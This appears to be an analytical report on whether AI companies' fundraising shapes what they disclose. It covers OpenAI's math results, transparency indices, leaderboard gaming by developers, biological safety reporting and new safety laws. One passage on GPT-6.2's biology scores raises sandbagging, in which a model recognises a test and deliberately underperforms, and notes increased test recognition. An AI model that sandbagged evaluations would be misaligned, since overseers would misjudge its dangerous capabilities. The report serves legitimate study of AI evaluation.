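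The similarity between the methods is weak evidence of copying. Both teams relied heavily on published work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations with a less well-behaved force can break down. An AI agent could have found that approach by searching the literature, without seeing anything private. Still, OpenAI learned from the rumour that solving one of these problems might be possible, which helps when deciding where to spend millions of dollars.

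Tao, who had been a vocal supporter of AI in mathematics, warned that a mere rumour of someone's work could now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, ION Analytics reported. Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas secret, which Tao thought would do "serious long-term damage" to the field. In Stein's model of wasted effort, a company's attempts to impress investors harm the company itself, but in Tao's scenario they would also harm mathematicians outside it, even if all the proofs were correct.

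### Hundreds of results in October

By 21 September, OpenAI's new model had resolved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the company was working with an independent group on how to review and communicate such results. The company drew on the group's advice for its next release, on 6 October, of 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. Chen's (2026) *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* used the larger number in its headline, but also reported OpenAI's warning that results not yet checked in Lean might contain mistakes.

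*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down OpenAI's release of mathematical results. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It provided complete Lean proofs for 42%. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Three withdrawals is few for a collection of this size, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. More errors may have remained, since most results did not yet have a complete Lean proof.

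This release shows fewer signs of staging than the earlier ones. OpenAI had tried thousands of problems across most areas of mathematics, not just a few famous ones. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues equate very roughly with 1 million to 20 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes result had used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

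OpenAI said that one of the most striking results had not come from its standard procedure. The result concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros lies in a region of which mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver. Leech and colleagues inferred that the proof took far more than three hours of computing. If so, OpenAI had again made a special effort on a problem of exceptional interest.

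OpenAI kept most of its method secret, publishing prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained that the company had not described the model's design, its training or the procedure that produced the proofs. He argued that outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the model had made a general advance or was exploiting computers' ability to check mathematics. He also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate, but he was mistaken, because OpenAI had published the number of problems it tried.

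His point about generality matters more to investors than to mathematicians. Mathematicians can use a correct theorem without knowing how the model found it, but an investor who wants to know whether the same model will be good at law or chemistry would learn much more from the method than from another hundred theorems.

### What a success rate tells an investor

OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The success rate depends on what counts as a success:

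| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but do not say which problems the 45% covered. Both rates could be accurate. Suppose a laboratory solves 90 of 200 problems that seem to suit its model, or 45%. It then tries 3,800 others and solves 282, or 7.4%. Its overall success rate has fallen to 372 of 4,000, or 9.3%, even though the model is as good as before.

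An investor told only that the model solved 372 problems knows it can produce a lot of new mathematics but not how reliable it is, because the count would be the same if OpenAI had tried 400 problems or 40,000.

The 45% rate sounds more like a measure of reliability, and an investor might take it to mean that the model will solve nearly half of a customer's hard problems. That would be justified only if those problems resembled the ones OpenAI had tested. The 9.3% rate is a better guide to how often the model succeeds on a large and varied collection of problems. It is still not the chance of solving any particular problem, because some of the 4,000 were surely much harder than others.

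Counting failed attempts also raises the apparent cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing costs very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI made almost 11 attempts per result, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove, and an investor who knew the full cost could reasonably remain impressed.

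These figures are of little use for predicting profits. Few companies buy mathematical proofs, and a model that solves 9.3% of problems that no human had solved could complete nearly 100% of ordinary office tasks. The figures are more useful for comparing one model with the next, if OpenAI gives both models the same problems and allows them the same effort.

### How OpenAI's disclosure changed

OpenAI became more open between August, when it published ten successes without a count of attempts, and October, when it published hundreds of results and included a count. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it wanted to promote "scientific transparency and openness", and promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI.

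On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described three new sets of manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. This modest description suggests that OpenAI cared about more than impressing investors. In November, the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still criticised a lack of transparency.

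This improvement came while OpenAI was struggling to raise money, so it counts against the simple idea that companies hide more as their need for money grows. Baruffaldi and colleagues likewise found that financially constrained companies published more research when investors knew less about them. But pressure from mathematicians probably explains the change better. They had publicly criticised the August release, and OpenAI needed their help to establish which of its results mattered.

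Mathematicians have unusual power to demand this because they can inspect a proof without the company's permission. Lean strengthens their position further by checking proofs automatically. A proof that passes is correct even if OpenAI published it purely to attract investors. A claim that a model's safeguards work depends much more on tests that only the company has seen.

### Evidence about the motive

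Several commentators have linked OpenAI's mathematical work to its plans to sell shares. In May 2026 the company announced that a model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* reported that OpenAI was expected to file for its share offering later that week. The company did not announce its filing until June. ION Analytics wrote in September that, to a sceptic, the Navier–Stokes effort could look like marketing meant to raise the value of OpenAI's shares before an offering in 2027.

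These are inferences from timing, which is weak evidence because OpenAI was seeking money for much of 2026. ION Analytics cites no internal message, budget or witness to show that OpenAI's fundraising influenced the work. ION Analytics also isn't disinterested, since its article mentions that the head of its parent company had urged businesses to keep their data away from the large AI companies.

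OpenAI's statements are the closest thing to direct evidence of its intent. The company wrote that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes result was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models", and that it did not intend to claim the $1 million prize. Sam Altman said the company had heard a rumour about Anthropic's models solving a major problem, and "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI therefore admitted that the result was a demonstration, which is enough to call it staged. But the admission doesn't establish that investors were the intended audience, since customers, recruits and governments also want to know how fast the models are improving.

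Rivalry explains the timing in the Navier–Stokes case better than fundraising does. OpenAI started on the day it heard the rumour and published hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge. If it had wanted the proof mainly for a funding round, it could have started on its own schedule. However, rivalry and fundraising are hard to separate when OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the same investors. Stronger evidence of a fundraising motive would be a record of executives moving computing power from customers to mathematics because of an upcoming investor meeting.

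### Similar announcements by Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's announcements show some of the same signs. In late July it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics used to protect secret information. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens, at least five times as much as OpenAI reported spending on its ten August results. In one prompt, Anthropic told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". That could mean Anthropic wanted something impressive to announce, but any ambitious researcher might give a colleague the same instruction.

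Anthropic had filed confidentially for its own share offering less than two months earlier. If timing were enough to show that OpenAI's August results were meant for investors, it would show the same about Anthropic's cryptography work. Anthropic had much more cash than OpenAI at the time, so a desperate need for money is unlikely to explain both.

Google DeepMind doesn't depend on outside funding rounds, so it offers a comparison with companies that do. In July 2025, it and OpenAI each tested a model on the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Both models solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The organisers had chosen the problems and everyone knew how many there were, so neither company could influence the selection or hide how many problems its model had failed to solve.

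OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers and published its score on 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind had the competition's graders mark its answers and waited until 21 July to publish its score. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received recognition. OpenAI said an organiser had asked it only to wait until after the ceremony.

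Google DeepMind's restraint fits the prediction that a laboratory inside a profitable company has less need to stage its successes. Its claims about GNoME don't, and two announcements are too few to settle the question. The olympiad suggests a practical way to reduce staging, which is to let outsiders choose the problems, grade the answers and decide when companies may publish their scores.

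## What laboratories' documents report and leave out

Outsiders have much less control over safety testing than over a mathematics competition, where they can set the problems and mark the answers. The developer usually chooses the safety tests, runs them and writes the report, so several research groups have compared what developers publish against a common checklist. If every developer leaves out the same item, the cause is probably something they share, but if only some do, the cause may be a difference between the companies, such as how badly they need money.

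### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company has disclosed a particular piece of information. For example, a company earns a point for revealing how much computing power it used, regardless of the amount.

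Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications and corrections raised the average score by almost ten points, to 41 out of 100. A company with enough staff to respond could therefore outscore an equally open company that lacked the staff.

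Developers published tests of their models' capabilities far more often than tests of their risks. Twelve of the 13 tested capabilities before release and published the results at release. Four did the same for risks (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI). Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, because capability results help sell a model and risk results could help someone sue its developer.

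The other nine companies may still have tested for risks, because a company that published its results late earned no point. Google was one of the nine, yet the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits it with a moderately detailed set of chemical and biological results for the same model generation. But 12 companies met the same deadline for the capability indicator.

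Fear of lawsuits would discourage disclosure even at a company that didn't need investors. The scores also fit poorly with the idea that needing money makes companies secretive. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% for disclosing safeguards, while Google earned 20% and 40%. Two of the three most open companies overall, AI21 Labs and Writer, are start-ups that depend on venture capital. Wan and colleagues concluded that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency.

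The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but companies did not necessarily become that much more secretive. The researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and deliberately made some indicators stricter.

Even published test results often lack the details a reader needs to interpret them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the instructions given to the model or the maximum length of its answer. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsider supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developer supplied none.

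For 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings, rather than the selection of a lucky run, could explain many of these disagreements, but readers can't check this if the settings aren't reported.

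### Private testing on a public leaderboard

A high rank on a public leaderboard is a success that anyone can understand. On Chatbot Arena, which LMArena operates, visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could enter several unnamed variants of a model on a leaderboard, see how each one scored and release only their favourite. The public never saw the other scores. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Including a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images raises Meta's count to 43.

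Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer could gain this way, but they give inconsistent figures of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. The usual arithmetic for the best of several attempts supports this objection, since a gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between scores, whereas a gain of 50 from 20 requires only about 27. LMArena estimated that the gain would be about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

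In a small experiment on the real leaderboard, the researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. A developer that enters many variants can still take advantage of chance. If the margins, of about 21 points each, are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high until further votes corrected it.

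Two variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and some of that gap may have been real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best variant gives users a better model, but this is true only if the developer releases the variant that earned the score. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters, and LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

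LMArena denied that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It had published the rules in March 2024, and any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the new model's score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. In an earlier reply it had stressed that it published only the released model's score. Willison objected that the unpublished scores would have helped outsiders judge how good each company was at building models.

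Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI. That would put OpenAI's total at roughly three to five, far below Meta's. Meta, like Google, was very profitable, so it probably didn't test so many models because it needed outside money.

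Singh and colleagues also found that training on conversations from the leaderboard can improve a model's performance on similar questions without improving it much elsewhere. When they increased the share of these conversations in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored this test, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be different. Still, the experiment illustrates Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern that people put effort into the tasks that others measure.

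### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Chatbot Arena at least applies the same voting system to every model. In biology, developers often use different tests, or different versions of the same one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It asks a developer to report:

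- the danger that the test relates to, which results would count as worrying or reassuring, and a sample question
- the number of questions and how people or software marked the answers
- the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active, and how the testers tried to draw out its best performance
- the scores, their margin of error and the number of runs
- a comparison with human experts, or a reason for leaving one out
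- the company's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Each item addresses a failing that the researchers had seen or feared. Some developers had compared a model with "humans" without saying how expert those humans were. Others had modified a published test without clearly explaining the changes. A developer might also test a model only with its safeguards on, so that a refusal to answer looks like ignorance. The model would then seem harmless until somebody found a way around the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck's conduct over rofecoxib as an example of what can go wrong when companies control the safety evidence.

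Some of these details could help someone do harm. In that case the standard lets the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a post in which its Canadian counterpart recommends "selective disclosure", where testers explain their methods but withhold hazardous material. This kind of selective disclosure is a precaution against misuse, so a company that followed the advice would omit details for reasons unrelated to investors.

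*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

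None of the three reports gave a sample question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities (elicitation), or said what specific result would have changed the company's conclusion. The incomplete description of elicitation matters most when judging a reassuring score.

The format of a test can hide progress. For example, OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on troubleshooting problems in virology. Each question asked for a single correct option, and both models scored 59%, so someone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. SecureBio, which had created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated the format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards,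 so this isn't evidence of concealment.

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which made the model look better by comparison. Even so, matching experts is more alarming than improving on an earlier model, and readers could not tell from the original report how the model compared with experts.

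STREAM rates the reporting of a test rather than its quality, so a developer could earn every point for a useless test by describing it fully. Its first version also covers only benchmarks, which made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. That version excludes trials with human participants. Of the seven developers that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers, only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

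### What outside evaluators need

When an outside evaluator publishes its own report, as SecureBio did with its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the developer has less control over what is disclosed. But the developer still decides how much the evaluator can see and for how long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often receive little technical information and have only days to work. Two outside groups, including UK AISI, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

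AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to do the assessment. For instance, if a developer asks an evaluator to measure a model's knowledge of virology but supplies only a version that refuses to discuss viruses, the evaluator can measure the refusals but not the knowledge. A common standard also saves time because developers and evaluators don't have to negotiate terms for every model.

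Charnock and colleagues think AEF-1 doesn't specify exactly which kind of access a given test needs, so they propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings, retrain it and see comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also increases the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. These are legitimate reasons to limit access, but a company that feared the result could also use them as an excuse.

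Governments have begun to work on the same problem. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued guidance on third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network consists of public bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

Reporting standards cover tests that a developer has already run, while a safety framework sets out what a company will do about severe risks, including which results will trigger stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

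Low scores are unsurprising in an industry with so little experience of managing these risks. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most had room for improvement. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity, or said only that they "may consider" an important step. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

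Vague wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promises. It can also help a company under funding pressure, since a policy that says managers "may" delay a launch lets them go ahead when investors are waiting. However, a company may also choose flexible wording because it doesn't know which safeguards a future model will need. Stelling and colleagues rated only the written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed policy would score better than a careful one with a vague policy.

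The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Rivalry could explain this without pressure from investors, although a company that paused while its rivals continued would probably find it harder to raise money.

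Seven experts assigned the institute's grades, applying their own weights to 37 indicators. The institute campaigns for caution about advanced AI, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company that disagreed with the statement could lose credit even if its testing were excellent. The grades are therefore less useful than the documents behind them, especially for judging small differences between companies.

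### Google compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

Google does the same as or worse than OpenAI and Anthropic on these measures, even though it is less short of money. This suggests that a shortage of money is not the main reason for gaps in safety documents.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosures, Wan and colleagues | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguard disclosures, Wan and colleagues | 80% | 80% | 40% |
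| Criteria at least partly met for one biological or chemical test, Reed and colleagues | 11 of 23 | 11 of 20 | 5 of 19 |
| Safety framework grade, Future of Life Institute | B- | C+ | C |
| Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | C+ | C | C |

The comparison covers only three companies, so it cannot isolate the effect of money. Google differs from the other two in size, legal exposure and the number of products it sells. Anthropic and OpenAI may also publish more because they need to convince investors, officials and recruits that they can be trusted. Baruffaldi and colleagues similarly found that financially constrained companies published more research. Most of the scores also predate OpenAI's fundraising difficulties of late 2026. Still, a shortage of cash cannot explain why Google left out so much.

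A company can score highly for disclosure without publishing its worst results. Suppose a system card reports no test of the model with its safeguards switched off. The company may have run the test and found alarming results, run it and found nothing, withheld the result on a government's advice, or never run it. An auditor who saw only the card would give the same mark in all four cases. As in Dye's model, an omission is more informative if the company's own framework commits it to running the test. An official can then ask whether the company broke that commitment or withheld the result, though this is harder when the framework is vague.

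### What companies study and allow staff to publish

Audits of system cards cannot show which research a company avoided. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with papers from six American universities. The companies' safety research had increasingly concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). The paper found gaps in research on problems that arise once people use the models, such as misinformation, addictive features, copyright, and errors in medicine and finance.

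Companies are unusually well placed to study these problems because they have records of how people use their products. They also face lawsuits over some of these problems, and a frank internal study could become evidence in court. But the researchers counted only published papers, and a company may have studied addiction thoroughly without publishing the findings. Governments had also asked the companies to do testing before release. The topics are therefore consistent with commercial caution but are not strong evidence of it.

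Staff accounts provide more direct evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and imposed a six-month delay on generative AI papers it considered strategic. One employee said the company was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals' models. Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. Delaying a paper can protect a valuable method from competitors, but that reason would not justify withholding an unfavourable safety comparison. However, the claim about such comparisons comes from an unnamed employee.

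In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more hesitant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, wrote in a parting message that his team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was bringing AI into the world. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of its economic research.

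Cunningham's message is better evidence than a guess based on timing, because he had worked on the research. But it suggests that the motive was advocacy rather than fundraising. Investors might welcome a finding that OpenAI's models can replace many workers, since employers would pay for them. Politicians and the public would be less pleased, so fear of regulation or a backlash explains reluctance to publish it better than a need to impress investors does.

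### What the law requires

American states have started to require safety documents that companies used to publish voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, because "we may consider a delay" is much harder to violate than "we will delay".

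SB 53 also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban comes close to covering distortion as defined here, but enforcing it against an omission requires someone to learn what was left out. The law protects whistleblowers partly for this reason, but it also lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

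New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is tiny compared with the $20 billion OpenAI was trying to raise in December 2026, so damage to a company's reputation would probably matter more than the fine.

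Securities law applies whenever a company sells shares, including privately. It prohibits false statements about facts that matter to investors, and true statements that mislead because they omit something important. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when human workers were doing most of them. None of the three cases concerned understating the dangers of AI.

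In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main federal rule against securities fraud to sue over a pure omission, meaning one that does not make any other statement misleading. Under that rule, a laboratory that says nothing about a biological test is therefore in a stronger position than one that calls its model safe while hiding a bad result. However, a company can be liable for omitting facts that it had a duty to include in the registration document for a public offering. Anthropic accepted that risk when it went public, which OpenAI had not yet done.

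Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who could see a laboratory's complete test records could compare its claims with its evidence and count the unpublished tests, as the antidepressant researchers did with the FDA's files. With only the finished reports, the auditor would have little more to work with than the public has now.

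## Biology: the same models in science announcements and in safety reports

A company's scientific announcements can be used as another check on its safety reports. If OpenAI told drug makers that a model was very good at biology and told officials that the same model was poor at it, at least one account would be incomplete. The comparison needs a rule for choosing documents, because anybody can make a large company look inconsistent by pairing its most enthusiastic announcement from one month with its most cautious safety report from another.

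### Choosing the documents

A fair rule is to pair the safety report on each company's latest flagship model with the life-science announcement that covers the same model and is closest in date.

OpenAI covered GPT-6.2 in a system card on 17 November 2026 and in a protein-design announcement on 24 November. Some results in the announcement, however, came from a different model that OpenAI uses only internally.

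Anthropic released its latest flagship model on 9 November as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is the same model for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, including some in biomedical research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the section on biological threats in the model's system card. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), opens with achievements in software, electronics, robotics, the physics of black holes and the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. None of these is biological, so the post is of little use for comparison with the card's biology section.

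Google's documents fit the rule even less well. On 28 October, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the company's strongest model and promoted its cybersecurity skills and its ability to work on long tasks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at length, but it covers another model in the family, so pairing the documents would compare Carbon's strengths with Argon's dangers.

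Only OpenAI's science announcements and safety reports are clearly comparable. Comparing them can reveal a mismatch at OpenAI, but without similar pairs from Anthropic and Google, nobody can tell whether a mismatch is related to OpenAI's greater need for money.

### What OpenAI reported about biological danger

OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 is High in biology and chemistry but not Critical. In the April 2025 version of the policy behind these ratings, a model is High if it can help people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process on its own once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

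Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher level, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (2026), partly because Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

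This way of rating depends heavily on what a model does badly. If developing a new weapon takes several rare skills and a model lacks one of them, excelling at another need not change its rating. A company can therefore honestly announce a striking advance in biology and leave the danger rating where it was. The company also has some discretion, because it decides which weaknesses are enough to keep the rating from rising.

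Mowshowitz found little change in OpenAI's biology scores. Compared with earlier results, the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse on the tests for a High rating and made small net progress on the tests for a Critical rating. He thought they probably didn't deserve a Critical rating, but he wasn't confident. His main worry was sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. This makes a low biology score less reassuring, though it doesn't mean the model held back.

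The card also describes exploratory tests that do not decide the rating. In one, EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent methods for predicting biological facts, such as how stable a protein is. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately, explaining that scientific creativity might lead to threats that are hard to foresee. Another test, from Sequitur, measures how much laboratory work the model can do alone. According to the passages that Turner quotes, OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result in this test. Until it does, no score can raise the model's rating or justify leaving it unchanged.

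In a small pilot exercise described in the card, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, in a secure setting. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. They wrote in an internal report that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. OpenAI published this conclusion but withheld the details, because specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas.

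The verdict is useful because the experts could judge the quality of an idea, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure. But it comes from a first trial of the method, in which two people imitated a beginner. The April 2025 definition of Critical partly concerns what a model can do for an expert, who would ask better questions and recognise a promising answer. The exercise is therefore better evidence about what a model can do for beginners than about what it can do for experts.

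### What OpenAI announced a week later

The protein announcement portrays the same model much more favorably. OpenAI published it alongside a preprint, *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*, with the subtitle "Beyond Specialized Models". OpenAI wrote that its models could design new proteins "using only reasoning and code" and seemed to draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology to do so.

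The main experiment was about binding proteins, which attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding, for example by blocking a signal that causes inflammation. Designing a binding protein usually takes three steps. A designer first finds a three-dimensional shape that fits the target, and then a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that will fold into that shape. Finally, software predicts which candidates are likely to work, so a laboratory needs to make only the best ones.

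GPT-6.2 did the first step for five targets. Specialised biology models supplied the sequences and screened the candidates. A company called Onava then made and tested the proteins. In a second round, the task was to rewrite the sequences of proteins that already had a working shape.

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
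| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Rewritten fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The last two success rates are much higher partly because the tasks are easier. The original proteins already bound their targets, so the new versions only had to keep that ability. Even so, for one target, half of the amino acids in the typical new sequence differed from the original, according to 凤凰网.

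In the first experiment, at least one design bound each of the five targets, but the successes were very unevenly spread. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for the next three, and 1 for the last. If that last design had failed, the result would have been four targets out of five.

OpenAI's success rate was also lower than that of RFdiffusion, an older specialised program that designs protein shapes. The original RFdiffusion paper, from 2023, reported that 19% of the designs tested bound, across five targets that included one of OpenAI's. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI acknowledged the lower rate but pointed out that the rate depends on how strictly researchers screen the candidates and what they count as binding.

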